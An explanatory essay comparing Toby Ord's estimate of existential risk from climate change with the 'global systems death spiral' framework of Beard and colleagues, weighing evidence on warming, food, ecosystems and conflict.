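# Beard and colleagues on climate change as a global catastrophic risk

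## Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change

A small group of researchers studies how likely climate change is to cause the collapse of civilisation worldwide or human extinction. In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change at about 1 in 1,000 over the next hundred years. Readers often contrast his estimate with *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2021), published in the journal *Futures* by Simon Beard and six colleagues, most of them at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Beard and colleagues argue that the greatest danger may lie in indirect effects. They neither cite Ord nor give a probability of their own, so the disagreement has to be inferred, and part of it is about words.

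A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm to human well-being on a global scale, up to and including extinction. There is no agreed threshold for how much harm qualifies. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the field, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) reports two proposals. One sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and the other at the deaths of a tenth of the world's population, about 80 times as many.

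An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) names two ways besides extinction that this potential could be lost, a "truly unrecoverable collapse" of civilisation across the globe and a dystopia with no way out. He says new dark ages would be terrible but fall outside the book's topic. A famine that killed two billion people and broke up most of the world's states would therefore be a global catastrophe on anyone's definition, but Ord would count it as existential only if the survivors and their descendants could never recover. His 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change covers only existential catastrophe, so it is compatible with a much higher chance of a global catastrophe.

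The direct effects of climate change are the harm done by the changed climate itself, most obviously through heat, while its indirect effects are the harm that comes through food, politics, war or other risks.

### How hot it could get

In a March 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Ord said he had hoped to dismiss the most extreme climate scenarios quickly but could not. One was the runaway greenhouse, in which the oceans evaporate, the water vapour traps more heat, and the Earth ends up like Venus. He found a good paper in *Nature* concluding that no amount of carbon dioxide could set this off without a brighter sun. He thought this was probably right, but was reluctant to treat one paper as conclusive. A related process, the moist greenhouse, stops earlier but could still add roughly 40°C, and some models do not rule it out. Ord expects neither, but said he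 could not exclude them with much confidence.

Ord found the Earth's past climate less reassuring than he had hoped. The planet has been much hotter than it is now without losing its oceans, but the evidence on ancient climates is patchy, the continents were arranged differently, and the present rate of warming may be unprecedented. Whether it is unprecedented is hard to check, because the temperature samples in the record are many thousands of years apart and would miss a short spike.

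Ord also considered feedbacks, by which warming causes more warming. He concentrated on two stores of carbon, the permafrost and the methane clathrates, an ice-like substance on the ocean floor. Each holds far more carbon than humanity has emitted so far. The clathrates hold about 5,000 gigatonnes, roughly the amount in all known fossil fuel reserves, and attempts to model burning those reserves give 9 to 13°C of warming. Scientists expect any large release to take many centuries, and other feedbacks reduce warming, but Ord complained that he could find no firm upper bound.

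Ord was also alarmed by more ordinary uncertainty about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. When he was writing, the standard range was 1.5 to 4.5°C, and scientists gave only about a two-thirds probability that the true value lay inside it. If emissions bring between one and two doublings of the pre-industrial level, that range implies warming of anywhere from 1.5°C (one doubling at the low end) to 9°C (two doublings at the high end). A plan to keep warming below 3°C usually aims at the median outcome, so it could deliver 5°C if sensitivity proves high. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, has since narrowed the likely range for sensitivity to 2.5 to 4°C, as ÓhÉigeartaigh reports. Ord's rough multiplication then gives 2.5 to 8°C of warming, which is still a wide range.

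### Why the figure is low, and why it is not zero

Ord takes extreme warming seriously, but he cannot find a way for it to end humanity. At around 10°C of warming, parts of the world would become too hot for people to live outdoors, but coasts and high plateaus such as Tibet would suffer much less. He looked at models of up to about 20°C of warming and still found substantial habitable areas. He sees no reason why this smaller habitable area could not support a civilisation. He told 80,000 Hours that if astronomers found a habitable planet with a third of the Earth's land, nobody would conclude that it could never support one.

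Robert Wiblin, one of the two interviewers, objected that a world that could feed only a billion people might have too few researchers and factories to sustain modern industry, and might never recover. Ord replied that humanity had already made a lot of progress when its population first reached a billion, and that the survivors would keep much of today's knowledge and have a very long time to rebuild. He conceded that some populations would be too small, since ten people could not get to space. When Arden Koehler, the other interviewer, raised partial losses of potential, he also conceded that these should count in proportion, so a catastrophe that halved humanity's prospects would be half as bad as one that ended them.

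These replies reasonably address whether enough of the planet would remain habitable. They do little to explain how eight billion people, who need food and can wage war, would adapt to a world with less habitable land. Ord says repeatedly that the transition would be very bad. But an argument about habitable land shows only that recovery is possible, and answering those who doubt it would happen requires a different argument.

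Ord does not put the risk at zero, even without a known mechanism for extinction or permanent collapse. He told 80,000 Hours that his estimate is 1 in 1,000 mainly because "our models aren't sufficiently good". Humanity may be changing the climate at an unprecedented speed, and scientists may not have examined the pathway that matters. Ord cites nuclear winter, the darkening and cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause, as a precedent. People worried that nuclear weapons might end humanity from the time the weapons first existed in 1945, but nobody described this mechanism until 1982 and 1983. Ord thinks the early worriers were right to worry, although they could not have said how it would happen.

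Climate scientists have since identified at least one possible surprise of this kind, though it concerns the amount of warming and doesn't explain how warming would kill people. In a 2019 model cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, low-lying cloud decks break up once carbon dioxide reaches about 1,300 parts per million, which adds a further 8°C of warming. That concentration is more than two doublings above the pre-industrial level, and the modellers stress how uncertain the result is.

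The 1 in 1,000 is therefore a judgement about how much we don't know. It was not calculated by adding up deaths from heat and hunger, so a better count of those deaths would not change it much. Ord hinted at its structure in an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, where he said we cannot be "more than maybe 99 percent sure" that humanity would survive a very severe warming event. If such warming had a 1 in 10 chance of happening and a 1% chance of causing catastrophe if it did, the combined risk would be 1 in 1,000. Ord does not derive his number this way, but his remark and his estimate fit together if he had something like this in mind. In a passage of the book quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, he asks readers to take his figures as showing only "the right order of magnitude".

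Even the order of magnitude of Ord's estimate is open to challenge. He gives nuclear war and other environmental damage about 1 in 1,000 each, the same as climate change, and puts the total existential risk from all sources at 1 in 6 for the century. A reviewer of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that there is little hard evidence about unprecedented events, and that a reader more sceptical in such cases could end up with a total of 1 in 1,000. Scepticism about models can also raise an estimate, and it is the reason Ord's climate figure is above zero.

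### Climate change as a risk factor

The 1 in 1,000 estimate also covers only part of what Ord says about climate change. He describes the rest using the concept of an existential risk factor, which is something that raises total existential risk. The size of a risk factor is how much lower that total would be without it.

Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might not itself end humanity, but the fear of it drives countries to build weapons and stops them from cooperating. Ord guesses that a guarantee against it would remove about a tenth of the existential risk this century, which he puts at 1 in 6. That is a reduction of about 1.7 percentage points. By this measure, preventing great-power war would do far more for humanity's survival than stopping every asteroid, and Ord thinks that people who care about existential risk have been too quick to leave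 peace work to others. He also warns that risk factors overlap, so one cannot add up their sizes. And because almost any good cause can pass for a risk factor, the concept may tempt people away from neglected dangers and towards whatever they already wanted to work on.

Ord's guess for climate change, which he calls very rough, is between 0.1% and 1%. The mechanism he has in mind is mostly political. Without climate change, the people who now devote their lives to fighting it could work on other things, and governments could use their limited willingness to cooperate on other dangers. When Koehler suggested that this made climate change mainly a distraction, Ord preferred to call it a stressor on national and international relations.

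On a literal reading of the definition, removing climate change would also remove its direct risk, so a fall of 0.1 percentage points would equal the direct risk of 1 in 1,000 and leave nothing for indirect effects. Ord probably meant only the indirect part, since he went on to compare it with the direct risk and called it "maybe a bit bigger". He was firmer with Fitch, and said that the role of climate change as a risk factor "looms even larger" than its direct risk. If he did mean only the indirect part, his full estimate runs from about 0.2% to 1.1%, and quoting 1 in 1,000 as his view of climate change leaves out at least half of it.

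### The trouble with double catastrophes

Ord thinks that what he calls double catastrophes, such as extreme warming combined with a terrible pandemic, are too unlikely to justify a higher estimate. Many people have the intuition that climate change is most dangerous in such combinations, because civilisation might survive either disaster but surely not both. He thinks this intuition ignores how small the product of two small probabilities is. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have a 1 in 10,000 chance of coinciding. If milder versions would be enough, and each had a 1 in 10 chance, the combination would have a 1 in 100 chance, which is no more than either severe event had alone.

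Nor does it help much, he argues, to let one disaster make the other likelier. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 per century. Suppose that there is a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that extreme warming would multiply the pandemic risk by ten. In the nineteen cases out of twenty without extreme warming the risk stays at 0.01%, and in the remaining case it is 0.1%. The average is

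0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 0.1% = 0.0145%.

If extreme warming multiplied the pandemic risk by ten, it would add 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth of the direct risk that Ord assigns to climate change. It would have to multiply the pandemic risk by about 200 to match the direct risk.

The added risk is the chance of the climate condition, times the risk being multiplied, times the proportional increase. This arithmetic is correct and gives good reason to dismiss many frightening stories, but the example assumes that the first two factors are small and that the two disasters are otherwise only weakly correlated. Ord himself says that the argument for double catastrophes would need a stronger correlation, and he doubts that pandemics provide one. When one disaster tends to cause the other, both are much more likely to happen. If the first event has a chance of 1 in 100 and causes the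 second half the time, both happen once in 200 times, fifty times as often as in the independent case. Beard and colleagues propose this kind of dependence in their "global systems death spiral", a loop in which failing social and ecological systems make each other worse.

Ord himself identified another exception. Extreme warming is unlikely, but some political strain from climate change is close to certain, and it could affect risks that are already large. He suggested to 80,000 Hours that the strain from even a median amount of warming might raise the biggest risks by about a tenth. He puts engineered pandemics at 1 in 30. If that figure already includes the extra tenth, climate change accounts for about 0.3 percentage points of it, nearly seventy times what the tenfold multiplier added for natural pandemics. Applying the same step to artificial intelligence, which he rates as a higher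 risk, would bring the total to about 1.2 points, slightly above the top of his own range. His suggestion was rough, so it would be unfair to hold him to these exact figures. Still, they show that his estimate is most sensitive to changes in the largest risks, where even a small proportional increase adds more than multiplying a small risk several times over. The size of that increase depends on governments, about which the climate models he consulted provide little information.

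Ord presented all of this as tentative. He said that few people had seriously tried to quantify such interactions, that nobody had really challenged his attempt, and that he would welcome the scariest cases anyone could construct. He referred his interviewers to the researchers at CSER, who he said think climate change is a much bigger existential risk than he does, largely because of risk factors and the possible collapse of civilisation.

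## The argument of Beard and colleagues

*Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* came out in February 2021, about a year after Ord's book. Its lead author, the moral philosopher Simon Beard, took responsibility for the overall argument. The other authors were Lauren Holt, Asaf Tzachor, Luke Kemp, Shahar Avin, Phil Torres and Haydn Belfield, all of whom except Torres worked at CSER. Beard and colleagues describe their work as a qualitative framework for bringing evidence together, and warn that it is not a complete risk assessment.

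The main idea is older than Ord's book. Beard and Belfield had already described the death spiral in *The Climate Crisis as an Existential Threat*, a podcast episode from the non-profit Future of Life Institute. CSER's announcement of the episode, *FLI Podcast* (2019), is dated 2 August 2019.

### A missing mechanism

Beard and colleagues begin by arguing that research on catastrophic climate risk is about where research on nuclear risk was in the early 1980s. Early fears about nuclear weapons were either vague or mistaken, like the worry that a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere, until the astronomer Carl Sagan set out the case for nuclear winter in 1983. Scientists still dispute the models behind it, but his work gave them a specific claim to debate. Beard and colleagues write that there is still "no clear and credible mechanism" by which climate change would lead to a global catastrophe.

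Ord uses the same history to justify an estimate above zero, but Beard and colleagues use it as a guide to method. Researchers first showed that a nuclear winter could happen, then worked out how many explosions it would take. Climate researchers usually work in the other direction, from emissions to temperatures to damage. Beard and colleagues propose that they start with the conditions that could bring down civilisation and work backwards to the climate scenarios that might produce those conditions.

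### What earlier assessments left out

Most of the studies that Beard and colleagues reviewed pick a dangerous temperature and estimate the chance of reaching it. John Halstead (2018) considered only well-established limits on human survival, such as heat stress. Sherwood and Huber estimated in 2010 that heat would become a serious problem for some regions at about 7°C of warming and for most of the world's population at about 11°C. In a 2015 report for the British Foreign Office, David King and colleagues thought 7°C very unlikely by the end of this century even with the highest emissions, but more likely than not during the next century.

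Other researchers set the danger level lower. Xu and Ramanathan (2017) called warming above 3°C catastrophic and warming above 5°C a possible existential threat, and gave a 5% chance of passing 5°C within eight decades. They formally labelled the higher category "unknown", according to UC San Diego's *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential "Existential" Threats*, and the Earth has not been that warm for at least 20 million years. In a report that had not been peer reviewed, Dunlop and Spratt (2017) warned of "outright chaos" at 3 to 4°C and put the chance of reaching that range at 50%, even if countries kept their promises under the Paris Agreement.

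The economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman (2015) chose 6°C, which they called an indisputable global catastrophe. They gave it a 3% chance with low to medium emissions and an 11% chance with medium to high emissions. The higher figure now looks too high. *Good news on climate change*, a later analysis, puts the chance of more than 6°C well below 1% on current policy, assuming that emissions stop by 2100. Renewable energy has become much cheaper than the models predicted, and climate scientists have narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. This is a large reduction in risk if the danger begins at 6°C, but it is less reassuring if a smaller amount of warming could start a chain of social failures.

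Beard and colleagues have three complaints about this literature. One is that it treats average temperature as the measure of danger, although greenhouse gases also change rainfall, ocean acidity and extreme weather, and local effects can differ greatly from the average. In a later chapter, *Existential Change*, Beard and Kemp (2024) argue that 3°C of warming might be manageable in a world with good technology and a lot of international cooperation, but catastrophic in a world of conflict and distrust.

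Beard and colleagues also distrust the models. Economists and climate scientists calibrate them on conditions close to the present, so they perform poorly in extreme scenarios. The models also mainly capture direct effects. Finally, the studies largely ignore how people would respond. Governments might cooperate and cut emissions faster, but they might also seize land and water, or try to cool the planet without asking their neighbours.

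These complaints apply less clearly to Ord. Beard and Kemp say he replaced the question of existential risk with the easier question of whether the direct effects of climate change would make the Earth uninhabitable. That reasonably describes much of the argument behind his 1 in 1,000 estimate, but it leaves out his separate estimate for climate change as a risk factor.

### The framework

Beard and colleagues accept that humans are very adaptable. They think a change can cause a global catastrophe only if it is too profound or too fast for people to adapt to, too complex for them to coordinate a response, or able to work against their efforts to adapt. Asteroid impacts and nuclear wars are profound and fast. They say climate change is probably neither, so their case has to depend on complexity and on changes that undo attempts to cope with them. To this extent they agree with Ord.

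Their framework has three stages. In the first, they assess the state of the whole Earth system using planetary boundaries, which are limits for nine features of the natural world, including the climate, the flows of nitrogen and phosphorus, and the health of ecosystems. The boundaries mark out the fairly stable conditions of the Holocene, the period since the last ice age in which civilisation arose. In their 2015 version, Will Steffen and colleagues judged that humanity had crossed the climate boundary into a zone of increasing risk, and had reached the high-risk zone for nitrogen and phosphorus and for the loss of ecosystems.

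Knowing only that a boundary has been crossed, we can predict little about what happens to people. Seth Baum and Itsuki Handoh therefore added the concept of human resilience, the ability to adapt when these global systems change. They look for the range of change over which an irreversible loss for humanity goes from nearly impossible to nearly certain. Nobody has rigorously located that range for any of the nine boundaries, and Beard and colleagues admit that researchers have so far applied the approach only informally.

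In the second stage, Beard and colleagues consider how environmental damage could reach people and spread. They draw on *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2018 paper by Avin, Wintle and colleagues that was reprinted in 2024. It defines a critical system as one that must work normally for humanity to survive in its present form. It arranges these systems in seven levels, from basic physics up through cells, organs, whole organisms and ecosystems to social and technological systems such as food supply and government. Systems at the higher levels depend on those below them and help keep the human population at its present size.

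Avin and colleagues point out that a failure in one region, such as a bad harvest, falls far short of a global catastrophe unless something spreads it. Air and ocean currents can spread it, as can trade and transport networks and things that copy themselves, like viruses or ideologies. In their example, dust from an asteroid impact travels round the world in the atmosphere and blocks the sunlight that the food system depends on. A cascade is the spread of failure from one critical system to others.

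Hin-Yan Liu and colleagues supplied the other part of this stage by separating hazard, vulnerability and exposure. The hazard is what does the harm, vulnerability is the weakness that lets it do harm, and exposure is the contact between the two. If a drought destroys a large grain harvest, the drought is the hazard. A country that relies on importing that grain is exposed, and it is vulnerable if it has no reserves and its government could not survive a doubling of bread prices. The same drought could do little harm to a country with full granaries. Beard and colleagues think that most earlier research treated climate change only as a hazard and considered only biological vulnerability, such as people's inability to survive extreme humid heat.

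The third stage concerns governance, and why societies might fail to prevent a danger they can see coming. Karin Kuhlemann distinguishes "sexy" risks, which are quick and technological, from "unsexy" ones, which build up slowly out of ordinary behaviour such as consumption. People easily leave the unsexy ones to the next generation, and their idea of what is normal shifts as things get worse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a world with little global government, in which many actors can each gain by doing slight damage that adds up to a disaster, though he does not expect climate change to do enough damage to count as one. Beard and colleagues add that a few actors, such as fossil fuel companies, have strong incentives to do great harm.

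### The loop, link by link

Beard and colleagues work through one example of a global systems death spiral, involving ecosystems, food and politics. Climate change puts pressure on all three, but once the spiral starts, each round of damage helps to cause the next.

The loop begins with ecological loss. Ecosystems provide pollination, fertile soil and clean water, and help control pests, so their decline makes food harder to grow. Beard and colleagues cite a 2011 United Nations report that desertification threatens a quarter of the Earth's land and already costs developing countries 4 to 8% of their GDP. They also cite a 2004 estimate that climate change could commit 15 to 37% of species to extinction by the middle of the century. That estimate is at the pessimistic end of the range. According to a synthesis of many studies reported in the 2019 assessment by IPBES, the intergovernmental panel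 on biodiversity, climate change puts 5% of species at risk of extinction at 2°C of warming and 16% at 4.3°C.

The effect of this ecological loss on civilisation is uncertain. Peter Kareiva and Valerie Carranza doubt that the loss could bring civilisation down, partly because species from elsewhere often replace those that disappear locally. Avin and colleagues think ecological collapse could threaten several critical systems. Beard and colleagues say that neither view rests on a rigorous analysis.

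The next link is food insecurity, which climate change increases directly through worse growing conditions in many regions, wider ranges for pests and diseases, and extreme weather that damages crops and the transport that carries them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rated the risk of unstable food supplies as very high at around 2°C of warming, with medium confidence. It also highlighted a study of 4°C of warming in which African yields fell by 19% for maize and 68% for beans. Critics reply that yields have been rising much faster than climate change is likely to reduce them. Beard and colleagues accept that food production has grown dramatically, but say their concern is a sudden disruption of the world's supply.

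Hunger and high prices can then contribute to conflict and state failure. Belfield told the Future of Life Institute that researchers at Anglia Ruskin University had linked many riots and civil wars to food shocks, and gave the Arab Spring as the best-known case. The paper acknowledges that the statistical evidence on climate and violence is more mixed. In a 2017 survey of the research, Adrien Detges found that extreme weather seems to matter more than long-term trends, and that it affects small-scale violence more than wars between countries. Climate change mostly seems to intensify other causes of conflict.

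Conflict and weak government in turn damage ecosystems, which completes the feedback loop. When a state breaks down, nobody monitors its forests and fisheries or enforces the rules that protect them. Belfield said that weak government was the strongest single predictor of biodiversity loss. Because conflict and weak government damage ecosystems directly, rather than by warming the climate, a spiral that had already started could continue even after warming stopped.

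Beard told the podcast that this was a pilot study of three connections that team members or close colleagues had already researched, and that the team had examined each one in only one direction. That was a sensible place to start, but the loop is a worked example, and the team did not search the possible loops for the most dangerous one. Much of the evidence also comes from individual countries or regions, and a worldwide spiral would need the failures to spread between them.

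### The link to nuclear war

Political breakdown could also lead to nuclear war. Beard and colleagues use a 2018 model by Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, who described 14 pathways to a nuclear exchange, including human error and the escalation of conventional wars. They counted 60 historical incidents that might have started an exchange, a little less than one a year, and these covered 12 of the 14 pathways. Since none led to nuclear war, Beard and colleagues infer that the world has often had to defuse crises and has been good at it. Climate change might weaken this ability, so that leaders already under strain escalate a crisis or mistake a false alarm for a real attack.

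Beard and colleagues know of no rigorous assessment of this effect, but it could matter in Ord's terms without being enormous. He puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 this century, so if climate change doubled that risk, it would add as much as he estimates for the direct effects. A doubling would be a large effect for one source of political strain, and the paper does not establish one.

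### How strong the feedback would have to be

A simple sum, which is an illustration and does not come from the paper, shows how much depends on the strength of the loop. Suppose that a climate shock does one unit of damage to ecosystems. The damage passes through food and politics and comes back as a further g units of ecological damage, where g is a fraction. That round causes another of size g × g, and so on. As long as g is below 1, the total is

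1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g).

If g is 0.2, the total damage is 1.25 times the first shock, so the loop makes things somewhat worse and then dies out. If g is 0.8, the total is 5 times the first shock. If g is 1, every round is as large as the one before, and the total grows without limit. Small differences in g matter a lot near 1, since going from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the total from 5 to 10 times the first shock.

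In a loop with three links, g is the product of the three. If each link passes on 60% of the damage it receives, g is only about 0.22. For g to reach 0.8, each would have to pass on about 93%. So one weak link is often enough to keep g low, for example if most governments can survive a food shortage. But a link can also amplify damage. If several countries panic and ban grain exports, a modest harvest failure can become a severe shortage for the countries that import from them.

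Beard and colleagues show that such a loop is possible, but they do not estimate g. Recent food price spikes and civil wars did not set off a worldwide spiral, so g has presumably been below 1 for shocks of that size. Beard and colleagues would answer that a highly connected world recovers easily from small shocks but has trouble containing large ones. If they are right, g rises with the size of the shock, and we could not learn from small shocks how large a shock must be for g to reach 1.

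Even then, real damage would not grow for ever. Beard told the Future of Life Institute that a spiral would end in some new stable state, although nobody can predict what that state would be like or how long it would take to reach.

### Why recovery might be harder this time

Historians and archaeologists have linked changes in climate to the collapse of many past societies, including the Akkadians, the lowland Maya and the Western Roman Empire. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has low confidence in such findings, because the records are limited and cause and effect are hard to separate. Many societies also adapted or recovered. Beard and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that modern societies would do the same.

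Earlier societies recovered in the stable climate of the Holocene, with healthy ecosystems around them. People who had to return to simple farming after a modern collapse would do so while the climate was still changing quickly. Modern economies also depend on each other so closely that the failure of a few important states or industries could bring down the rest. On the podcast, Belfield relayed Kemp's comparison of this to a ladder. When an ancient state fell, most people dropped one rung and went back to farming, but modern societies have removed the lower rungs as they climbed.

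This challenges Ord more directly than anything the paper says about temperature, because his case for recovery relies on what survivors would still know. Beard argued on the podcast that people cannot learn farming from a book and need long practice. The point is strong for the first years after a collapse, when many people could starve. It is weaker over centuries, and many people in poorer countries still farm for a living. So the ladder gives a good reason to expect a collapse to kill more people than past ones did, but a less convincing reason to expect it to be permanent. A year later, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called the subject "dangerously underexplored" in *Climate Endgame*.

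### No-regrets measures

A spiral can be interrupted at several points. Beard and colleagues want governments to keep national registers of catastrophic risks and train civil servants to think about the long term. They suggest "tail risk treaties", in which states promise in advance to take stronger action if the climate turns out worse than expected. They also want more diversity and spare capacity in ecosystems and economies, even if this makes them somewhat less efficient, so that one failure is less likely to cause others.

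Beard and colleagues put most weight on "no-regrets" measures, such as energy efficiency, electric vehicles and giving up coal, which would be worth taking even if climate change were not a problem. According to research they cite, the health damage from coal-fired power in the United States costs between 0.8 and 5.6 times the economic value the industry adds. They conclude that cutting emissions is not a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the others do. This fits awkwardly with their use of Bostrom, whose account depends on very many actors gaining from actions that each do a little harm. If cutting emissions benefits each country, the main obstacles are companies that would lose money and governments that don't count the effects on health.

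Beard and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that pressing for more aggressive cuts in emissions would do more harm than good. This is persuasive for no-regrets measures, which a government would have reason to adopt even if it thought the death spiral very improbable. Spare capacity in the food system is harder to justify in this way, because it costs money every year and may never be needed. A government deciding how much to buy would need some idea of how likely a spiral is.

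## Evidence on the links from warming to collapse

### Extreme warming

Extreme warming looks less likely than it did when Ord wrote his book, and in *The Precipice Revisited* (2024) he says this lowers the existential risk from climate change. He gives two reasons. First, many of the direst predictions assumed RCP8.5, the highest of four standard emissions pathways, and the world is now clearly heading somewhere between the two lowest. Second, the estimated range for climate sensitivity has narrowed. When he wrote the book, there was about a 1 in 6 chance that sensitivity was above 4.5°C, and much of the existential risk came from those cases. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) now thinks it 95% likely that sensitivity is below 5°C. Ord adds that people's efforts reduced the danger from emissions, whereas the news about sensitivity only shows that the danger was always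 smaller than scientists feared. He does not update his 1 in 1,000 estimate of the existential risk.

Kemp and colleagues take a more pessimistic figure from the same IPCC report, an 18% chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5°C. This is hard to reconcile with the 5% chance that it exceeds 5°C, because the remaining 13% would have to fall between 4.5°C and 5°C, above the IPCC's likely range.

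Halstead, in *Climate Change & Longtermism* (2022), put the most likely warming on current policy at about 2.7°C by the end of the century. He put the chance of 4°C at around 5% and the chance of 6°C at well below 1%. More recent projections are close to his central estimate. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), published in November, also gives 2.7°C on current policies. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projected a slightly higher 2.8°C in its *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), down from 3.1°C a year earlier. It projected 2.8°C again in October 2026, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces part of UNEP's text.

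But Halstead also expected climate policy to become stronger, and the recent evidence on that is less encouraging. Beament (2026) reports in *World goes over climate cliff* that Climate Action Tracker's figure, which dipped to 2.6°C in 2025, has returned to its 2021 to 2024 level. The group says that collective action has stalled for five years running. Since the central estimate is roughly where it was, there is no obvious reason to change Halstead's odds for 4°C or 6°C much. Those odds still cover only this century, and emissions may continue after 2100.

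Halstead also thinks the worst case is milder than people once thought. He estimates that 1 to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon are recoverable from fossil fuels, whereas older studies assumed that 5 or even 10 trillion remained. Burning all the recoverable carbon would most likely cause 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than 9.5°C. A runaway greenhouse would need a carbon dioxide concentration of at least 3,000 parts per million, which he considers unreachable. He built several models of the risk of human extinction from the direct effects of climate change, and struggled to get it above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

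The estimate of 1 in 100,000 is a hundred times lower than Ord's 1 in 1,000, although Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse and allows for doubt about the models. Halstead's evidence from the Earth's past reduces that doubt. Global temperatures have been more than 17°C higher than now several times without killing all life, and since the start of the Cretaceous, 145 million years ago, hot or rapidly warming periods have not coincided with ecological disaster. Someone who worries about an unknown mechanism will still think 1 in 100,000 leaves too little margin for error.

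Moderate emissions could have extreme results mainly through tipping points. Besides the break-up of low clouds, which would need far more carbon dioxide than he expects, Halstead worries most about ocean currents and Antarctic ice. The Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation carries heat northwards, and its collapse would probably weaken the monsoons in India and West Africa. Models put the chance of that collapse at 1 to 5% at 4°C of warming, which he thinks is probably an underestimate. Collapse of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet could raise the sea by around 5 metres in a century. Kemp and colleagues cite a model in which about 2°C of warming makes the loss of that ice sheet irreversible, and current policies would take the world past 2°C. The speed of the loss would then matter a great deal, since a rise spread over a thousand years would leave time to move cities. UNEP warned in 2026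 that every fraction of a degree above 1.5°C increases the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean circulation and coral, but the warning gives no odds for any of these changes.

The debate has also shifted because extreme warming now looks less likely. One commenter on *Good news on climate change* observed that optimists and pessimists now mostly disagree about how much damage 2 to 4°C of warming would do.

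### Food and ecosystems

Beard and colleagues posted *Assessing Climate Change's Contribution to Global Catastrophic Risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a critic whom another commenter identified as Halstead challenged the link from climate to food. The critic wrote that yields of almost all crops had risen greatly since 1980, despite about 0.8°C of warming. The paper's estimates of climate damage are typically yield losses of up to 20% for major crops at 5°C of warming, while projections in various studies show yields growing by 25 to 150% by 2050.

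On the critic's numbers, the outcome for yields depends heavily on the rate of progress. A 25% gain followed by a 20% loss leaves yields unchanged (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), with more people to feed. A 150% gain followed by the same loss doubles them. The first case is harsher than anything likely by 2050, because the world will not be 5°C warmer by then.

The critic also reviewed the other stresses that Beard and colleagues list. Phosphorus, a fertiliser ingredient, seemed the weakest concern, because the International Fertilizer Development Center estimated that reserves would last 300 to 400 years at current rates of production. Soil erosion reduces yields by about 0.3% a year, which would add up to roughly 10% by 2050. Farming makes up only about 4% of the world economy, so countries could afford to spend more on irrigation or desalination if water shortages became dangerous.

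One of the authors replied that the paper was about sudden shocks, and that researchers should ask how a shock spreads through connected systems rather than whether it is a catastrophe by itself. The critic answered that the food system will be much less vulnerable in future than today, and that some other event would have to do "99% of the work" in causing a global food catastrophe. Another commenter, who had studied the subject for German policymakers, agreed that a global shortfall was very unlikely, but expected unequal access to food to cause famines in some places and was very worried about the political instability that could follow.

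The critic was right about phosphorus and that the paper should have given more context for its figure of 15 to 37% of species, which other researchers have heavily criticised. The critic added that even the much lower IPBES figures count species "at risk" of extinction, a weaker condition than being committed to extinction. None of the authors replied to this point.

Halstead argues the case on agriculture more fully in his report. He cites projections in which the average person eats more than today even at 4°C of warming, because farming keeps improving. He accepts that warming would still do a lot of harm despite this higher average, since poor countries at low latitudes would suffer most and may not grow richer. He also thinks the risk of ecosystem collapse destroying farming worldwide is minimal. His reasons include that extinctions have mainly occurred on islands and that the number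 of species in any given place has been fairly stable.

Averages over decades are a poor guide to a single terrible year, however, and the evidence on single years supports Beard and colleagues more. Kemp and colleagues cite a study of the four leading maize-growing regions, in which the yearly chance of production losses above 10% is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Even at 2°C, the chance of at least one such loss in a decade is about 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰) if the years are independent.

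A 10% loss from a harvest that has grown by half would still leave more maize than people grow today, so Halstead's argument about the trend holds. But people and livestock will by then depend on the larger harvest, and prices rise when a harvest suddenly falls short of what buyers expected. One such year would cause hardship but would not bring down the food system unless it set off a wider breakdown.

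### Civil war and war between great powers

Halstead reports that researchers agree climate has so far been a much weaker cause of civil conflict than poverty or a weak state, but disagree strongly about the future. A well-known analysis of many studies, by Marshall Burke and colleagues, implies that 2°C of warming would raise the risk of civil conflict by around 50% and 4°C by around 100%. Halstead thinks these figures are probably at least twice as high as they should be, partly because most of the data come from Africa and partly because studies that find an effect are more likely to be published.

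He is more concerned about war between great powers, which have far more destructive weapons and could race to develop new ones. But he finds most of the proposed routes from climate change to such a war unconvincing, including the popular example of conflict over water. The only recorded war fought purely over water took place about 4,500 years ago between two Mesopotamian cities, while countries signed more than 3,600 water treaties between 805 and 1984. The commission that manages the Indus river kept operating through two wars between India and Pakistan. Economic hardship is not a reliable cause of war either, and some of the worst wars have come near the end of economic booms.

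The route through civil conflict has better support. One study found that a civil war raises the chance of a military dispute between two countries by 50 to 80%. Refugees can also raise this risk, as in 1971, when people fled from East Pakistan to India and India then invaded. During the Syrian civil war, American commandos destroyed a force of Russian mercenaries. Some scholars think drought helped to cause that war, but others strongly dispute this.

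Halstead can't see how a warmer climate would make much difference to the United States' rivalries with China and Russia. Tension with China comes mainly from its growing power and from Taiwan, and tension with Russia from NATO's expansion or Russian nationalism. India and Pakistan are a more plausible case. They have nuclear weapons and a long dispute over Kashmir, about 40% of their workers are in farming, and they are in the region that heat will affect most.

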